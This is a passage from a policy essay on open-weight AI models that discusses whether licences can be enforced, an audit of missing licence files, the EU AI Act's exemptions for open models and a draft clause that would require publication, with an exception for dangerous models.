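Publicity can also put pressure on a user. In March 2026 programmers noticed that Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without mentioning it in the announcement. Kimi's licence is the MIT licence with an added rule that very large commercial products must display the model's name. Cursor then acknowledged the source, and Moonshot said that Cursor had been using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement. No court decided whether Cursor had breached the licence. The episode suggests that embarrassment can lead a company to give credit if it depends on programmers' goodwill. Embarrassment would not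 have worked on the developers of ChatBIT, who had named Llama in their own paper.

Public authorities can act without relying on a licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's law on unfair business practices, so it did not matter whether the operators had accepted any licence terms.

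Unenforceable terms can still deter people who want to obey them, including safety researchers and cautious companies, while criminals have less reason to care. Llama 3.2's policy forbids users to remove safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research, so someone who tests how easily those measures fail risks breaking it.

### Missing licence files

A contract can bind later users only if they see it, so it matters how often licences stay with the files they cover. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined this for datasets, models and the programs that use them. They began with all 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those that at least one person had liked, along with the older models they came from. From these, they selected models with named training datasets and searched GitHub for programs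 that loaded them. This produced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to a program.

In 28,724 of the chains, all three parts were labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues used a scanning program to look for both, and counted the licence text as present if the program found at least 90 per cent of it.

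| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Programs | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Prominent organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of them, only seven had both the licence text and the notice. This is probably because Hugging Face lets people choose a licence from a list and records it as a label, whereas GitHub users are used to adding a licence file.

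For the few datasets and models that had both, Jewitt and colleagues then checked whether later users had kept the notice. Users had kept it in 16 of 58 cases where they trained a model on such a dataset, and in 121 of 2,104 cases where they used such a model in a program.

The scanner looked only at files whose names suggested a licence, notice or description. In a check, this method found about 94 per cent of what full scans found, and the shortfall is far too small to explain the results. However, the chains may not be typical of Hugging Face, because only 7 per cent of its models have their training data listed.

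The audit did not cover Llama or RAIL licences. People might take more care with the lists of forbidden uses in these licences than with a routine notice. But the licences also impose more obligations, and Henderson and Lemley report that users regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that if a licence is missing, someone who reuses a model may not have permission to do so and could face a copyright claim. This is a real concern for datasets and program code. It is much less of a concern for models if their weights have no copyright, because users would not need permission.

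### Share-alike terms on weights

Share-alike terms are hard to enforce for the same reason as bans on use, though supporters of openness may be glad that the bans are weak. Suppose that a laboratory publishes a model under a licence that forbids its use for warfare and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the weights. A start-up downloads the model from a site that has removed the licence, fine-tunes it to select targets for missiles, and sells the result to an army as a closed product. If the weights have no copyright, the laboratory cannot stop the sale or make the start-up publish its version.

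The laboratory might still be able to enforce its licence against a customer who had clicked to accept it. But share-alike terms have succeeded in software because they bind people who never signed anything, whereas a contract binds only those who agree to it. Copyright law may also be more likely to pre-empt a share-alike term than a ban on use in warfare, since share-alike regulates copying and adapting, which copyright law already covers.

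If the weights contain a recognisable copy of a song or a program, the songwriter or programmer has a copyright even if the laboratory has none. They could sue both the laboratory and the start-up, wherever the start-up got the file, but the claim would protect only their own work, as in the Munich cases.

A reciprocal openness obligation could therefore bind a model's maker but not anyone who later builds on the model. Neither a statute nor a rule based on the rights of Wikipedia's editors or GPL programmers depends on whether weights are protected by copyright. But once the maker had complied, another company could take the published weights, improve them and keep the improved version closed. A legislature that wanted later versions to stay open would have to write that requirement into the law itself.

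### Laws that rely on licences

Some policymakers have treated licences as a safeguard. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on open models in 2024, Meta cited Llama 2's acceptable-use policy as one of its protections. The agency's report considered letting a government body approve a model's licence before the model's release. Such approval would improve the licence's wording but would not make it easier to enforce.

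California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images and other media so that people can trace where they came from. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to preserve the system's ability to add these marks. If it learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that revocation will achieve much, because the licence itself may be unenforceable. The Act also requires licensees to stop using the system after revocation, and the state can enforce that requirement separately from the licence. But a person who took the weights from an unofficial copy could argue that they were never a licensee.

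Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly. A law against making sexual images of people without their consent applies to everyone, whichever model they used and however they got it. It also goes through a political process, whereas a company's terms need not serve the public. Terms that ban all medical uses, for instance, could keep a helpful tool from patients. They accept that private terms can prohibit some conduct that American legislators can't, because the First Amendment protects much hateful or false speech from government bans.

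## The EU AI Act and exceptions for dangerous models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers directly, so they apply whether or not anyone accepted a licence and whether or not copyright covers model weights. The Act exempts developers who publish their models from some of these duties, except for the most capable models, but it does not require anyone to publish. A law that required developers to open their models would need a similar exception for the most capable ones, and the Act already has a procedure for identifying them.

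### What an open model escapes

The relief applies to "general-purpose" models, which include most large language models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A protein model such as AlphaFold 3 does neither, so these rules do not cover it.

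The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law's text as of 27 July 2026, lists four duties for developers of general-purpose models. Article 54 adds a fifth for developers based outside the EU, and Article 55 adds several for models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
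| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
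| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the relief, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and how to use it. The developer can keep the training code private, so a model that fails the Open Source AI Definition may still qualify. This modest reduction in paperwork may matter to a university group, but it would hardly persuade a company to give up a closed product that earns millions.

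The duties that remain for open developers are more useful to the public. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer respected copyright. Open developers therefore still have to summarise their training content and respect opt-outs from the EU's text-and-data-mining exception. The summary gives a little back to the people whose work went into a model. But closed developers have to provide one too, and it is of almost no use to an attacker.

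The Act treats finished AI systems separately from models. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that open-source systems are outside the Act unless they are high-risk, have to meet certain transparency rules or fall under its list of banned practices. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), since 2 December 2026 that list has included systems that make child abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack effective safeguards. An open licence does not exempt a system from the ban, and it is unclear whether safeguards count as effective if anyone who downloads the system can remove them.

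### Where the relief ends

The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent abilities or impact.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. The initial run for the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, therefore took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. DeepSeek V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, so a model of that design would reach the threshold after training on about 34 trillion tokens.

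Computation is easy to measure before training ends, but it is a poor guide to danger. For example, Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without removing material on cyberattacks. That version was better at hacking, but a count of operations could barely distinguish the two. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that dozens of models would soon pass the threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

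This summer's amendments left the threshold in place. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, and the relief for open models in Article 53 is unchanged.

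The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) lists fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, access to models for testing, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

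A developer can still publish a systemic-risk model's weights if it meets the Article 55 duties, but some of those duties are poorly suited to open weights. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model, which mainly makes sense before the weights are published. An order to recall published weights would take them off the developer's own page but do little about copies elsewhere. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's refusals uses far less than that.

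*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes a similar point about enforcement. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of starting to investigate it in 2025, but people could still download the weights. CEPS thinks the legal text is mostly adequate and that the EU should now impose duties on sites that distribute the files, such as Hugging Face. That would make dangerous models harder for casual users to find, though it would not affect copies on private disks.

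### Three licences under the guidelines

A law that compelled openness would have to define an open licence, and the guidelines give one regulator's definition. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and share the model without paying. The licence may require credit and may require people who share modified versions to use the same terms. It cannot limit the model to research or non-commercial use, or require large companies to seek separate permission. A developer also loses the exception if it offers the model only through a website that charges users or shows them advertisements.

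A licence must generally allow use for any purpose, but it may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

| Licence | Result under the guidelines | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT, as for DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | Requires only that people keep the notice |
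| Llama 4 | Not open | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| BLOOM's responsible AI licence | Uncertain | Some bans look proportionate, while others may be too broad |

The MIT licence settles only the first condition for the relief. DeepSeek would still lose it if V4-Pro posed systemic risk.

Llama 4's licence would not qualify as open source under the EU guidelines even without its limit on user numbers, because it withholds the multimodal models from people based in the EU. The guidelines let developers check users' identities for safety, but not discriminate unfairly by country of origin.

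BLOOM's licence is harder to judge. Its ban on exploiting minors should pass easily, and its ban on predicting who will commit a crime protects fundamental rights. But its ban on "medical advice" also covers a harmless leaflet about hay fever, and its ban on breaking any applicable law is not limited to serious risks. The developer could lose the relief over one disproportionate term, so a short licence that forbids only malware and weapons would be safer than BLOOM's list of 13 banned uses.

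The European Commission therefore accepts some licences that the Open Source Initiative rejects. This would let a legislature require publication and still permit safety terms. But the terms would deter only people who fear being caught, so the legislature would still need another way to deal with models too dangerous to publish.

### Five limits on a duty to publish

A capability threshold exempts every model that scores above a dangerous level on chosen tests. The public keeps most of its claim, since most models score far below that level. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would divide models this way, keeping open weights in its two lower tiers and ruling them out in the third. However, a fixed threshold becomes outdated. A model that is alarming this year may be ordinary next year, and its developer could keep withholding it unless someone revises the tests.

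Delayed release deals with this by setting a date, for example a year after the model first goes on sale. A date is hard to manipulate, and defenders know how long they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. Releasing a model after a year would therefore add little risk in most cases, but it would also give the public little it could not already download. A year's delay for AlphaFold 3 would have ended in May 2025, when Chai-1 and Boltz-1 were already available. The release would also go ahead even if hospitals had not finished their repairs.

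Under staged release, a developer widens access to a model as it learns more about the risks. *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 report on open models by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, considers making this compulsory. One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested starting with research papers and the model's architecture, then offering hosted access, and publishing the weights last. A developer can still withdraw a model while access is hosted, but not after publishing the weights. If the law let developers decide when to publish the weights, many would probably stop at hosted access.

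The same NTIA report, as Henderson and Lemley quote it, suggests that an agency could review and approve licences before developers release weights. This review could remove user caps and vague prohibitions, so it is a reasonable way to check that a release is really open. But it is a poor way to decide whether a release is safe, because the public, including any attacker, would still receive the whole model.

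Structured access would let the people whose material helped build a model use it under supervision, without giving anyone the weights. A maintainer of an open-source program could search her own code for flaws, and a scientist who had added structures to the Protein Data Bank could test how drugs bind to them. This works best for identifiable groups of contributors. Nearly everyone who has written online has contributed to a large language model, so giving them all a right of access would amount to running a public service with identity checks.

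| Limit | What the public receives | What it does not receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | Every model below the threshold | Models above it, perhaps permanently |
| Delayed release | Every model, after a fixed time | The newest models |
| Staged release | Information, then hosted use, then weights | Weights, if the developer never reaches the last stage |
| Licence review | Every model, on approved terms | Legal permission for some uses |
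| Structured access | Supervised use for identified contributors | The weights, and any access for other people |

These limits can be combined. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends staged or supervised access for models with tolerable risks. If a model crosses a red line for a particular kind of harm, the framework suspends release until the model has been evaluated again. *Beyond the Binary* also favours several tiers, and bases the decision on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk".

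### Who decides that a model is dangerous

If a duty to publish models had an exception for dangerous ones, developers could protect a valuable product by arguing that it was dangerous. The AI Act currently gives them reason to argue that their models are safe, because a finding of systemic risk brings extra duties under Article 55. A legislature could require any developer that claimed the exception to accept those duties, and bar it from telling the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk. This would discourage small developers from exaggerating the danger, but the largest ones already have those duties.

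The European Commission's *Article 52* offers a procedure that a safety exception could borrow. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the test for advanced abilities. It may argue that the model is exceptional, but must prove it. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a new assessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission also publishes a list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders can notice an odd omission. Under an openness duty, a developer seeking an exception would have to prove that its model is dangerous, rather than safe.

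The agency would need its own testers. CEPS warns against relying on developers to assess themselves, and reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. A law could make access a condition of applying for the exception. The testers should examine the model after removing its refusals, as attackers will, and after some fine-tuning. They should then run the best open models on the same tasks, because the exception should depend on the marginal risk.

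Even a hopeless application could be profitable if it delayed publication. As an invented example, suppose a developer earns an extra $1 million a month by keeping its model closed. A review takes two months and costs the developer $300,000, and a certificate would let it withhold the model for another six months. The model is harmless, but the developer thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of fooling the agency.

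| If the application fails | Expected gain from a false claim |
| --- | --- |
| The developer keeps its profit from the delay | $2.3 million |
| It repays that profit | $0.5 million |
| It repays the profit and pays a $1 million penalty | A loss of $0.4 million |

The penalty is an effective deterrent, but it would also frighten an honest developer who was unsure about a model's dangers. That developer might publish the model to avoid the risk of a penalty, and nobody could undo the release if the model proved dangerous. Better testing is a safer deterrent. If it cut the chance of fooling the agency from 10 to 3 per cent, repayment alone would turn the expected gain into a loss of about $60,000.

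Developers could also make their models more dangerous on purpose to qualify for an exception, for example by adding hacking exercises to the training, which would cost little. To prevent this, the law could require developers to remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest of the model, if they can do so at a reasonable cost. Evo 2's developers did something like this with viral genomes, but the small effect of Moonshot's filtering suggests that it would be less useful for hacking.

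A certificate should also expire. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists events that should prompt a new review, including the release of strong foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and a developer's failure to adopt promised protections. Some of these make withholding less worthwhile because attackers already have a substitute, while others make release more dangerous. Many small increases over existing models can also add up, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to check periodically whether "cumulative capability trends" have shifted the right threshold for release.

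MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open models. MacCarthy wants the reviews to cover them and the government to ban any that fail. Critics reply that criminals would download a banned model anyway. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun control disarms only the law-abiding, and says a ban can be enforced against the websites and cloud companies that most people need to download and run a model. The comparison is fairly good for a model that needs a dozen expensive processors, but much weaker for one that runs on a laptop.

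### A draft clause applied to three models

The following clause is an illustration. It does not come from any law or proposal.

1. **Trigger.** A developer that trains a model mainly on data anyone can reach, and offers it to people outside the company, has 90 days to publish the items in point 2.
2. **Items to publish.** These are the weights, the code for training and running the model, and a full description of the training data, all under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them.
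3. **Exception.** The developer may withhold the weights and training code if publishing them would enable serious harm that existing open models do not, and if it cannot remove the dangerous ability at a reasonable cost. It must still publish the data description and give contributors supervised access.
4. **Certifier.** A public agency decides within 60 days, using its own tests. The developer need not publish in the meantime, but if its application fails it must repay what it earned from the delay.
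5. **Expiry.** A certificate lasts six months. To renew it, the developer must prove its case again by comparison with the open models then available. The old certificate remains valid until the agency decides.

The first example is a code model with 3 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens from public repositories. By the six-operations rule, its training took about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, too few for the AI Act's general-purpose rules, but the clause covers it. Once the developer sells access, it has 90 days to publish the weights. The developer might claim that the model can find security flaws, but the agency would compare it with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, and refuse the certificate. Programmers would gain a model that fits on an ordinary laptop. The legislature would also have to deal with any code the model had memorised, because an order to publish the weights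 does not mean that the people who wrote that code have given permission.

The protein model resembles AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind opened that model's website on 8 May 2024, so the clause would have required publication by 6 August. The company could have asked for a certificate, since no open model was as good at the time. But its scientists had said that the benefits far outweighed any added risk of bioweapons, and the agency would probably have quoted them. Drug companies would have had the weights about a month before Chai-1 appeared. That is a small gain for such a strong duty, which the company could have avoided by keeping the model for its own drug research instead of opening the website.

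The third model resembles Claude Mythos Preview. Offering it to the Project Glasswing partners on 7 April 2026 would have triggered the duty, and the developer would have applied for a certificate the same day. The government tests and the flaws the model had found in widely used programs would have been strong evidence for granting it. If the agency had taken the full 60 days, the certificate would have run from early June to early December.

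Renewal would be a closer decision. In July, Kimi K3 did worse than Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network. Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger, and its weights have been public since November, but Moonshot tested it on different tasks, so the agency would have to test both models on the same tasks. If K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos Preview, publishing Mythos Preview would give attackers little extra help, even if many hospitals still had repairs to make. If K3.1 Pro did much worse, the agency should renew the certificate.

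In the meantime, maintainers whose code the model was trained on could use it to search their own projects. Anthropic already offers some of them access, but under the clause their access would not depend on whether Anthropic chose them as partners.

The clause would become harder to manage if several countries adopted it. Suppose a French agency certified a model as too dangerous to publish and a Brazilian agency refused to do so. The developer would have to publish the weights in Brazil, and people in France could download them within minutes. The agency with the highest standard of proof for danger would in effect decide for every country. Countries could agree to recognise one another's certificates, but developers would then apply to whichever agency granted them most readily.
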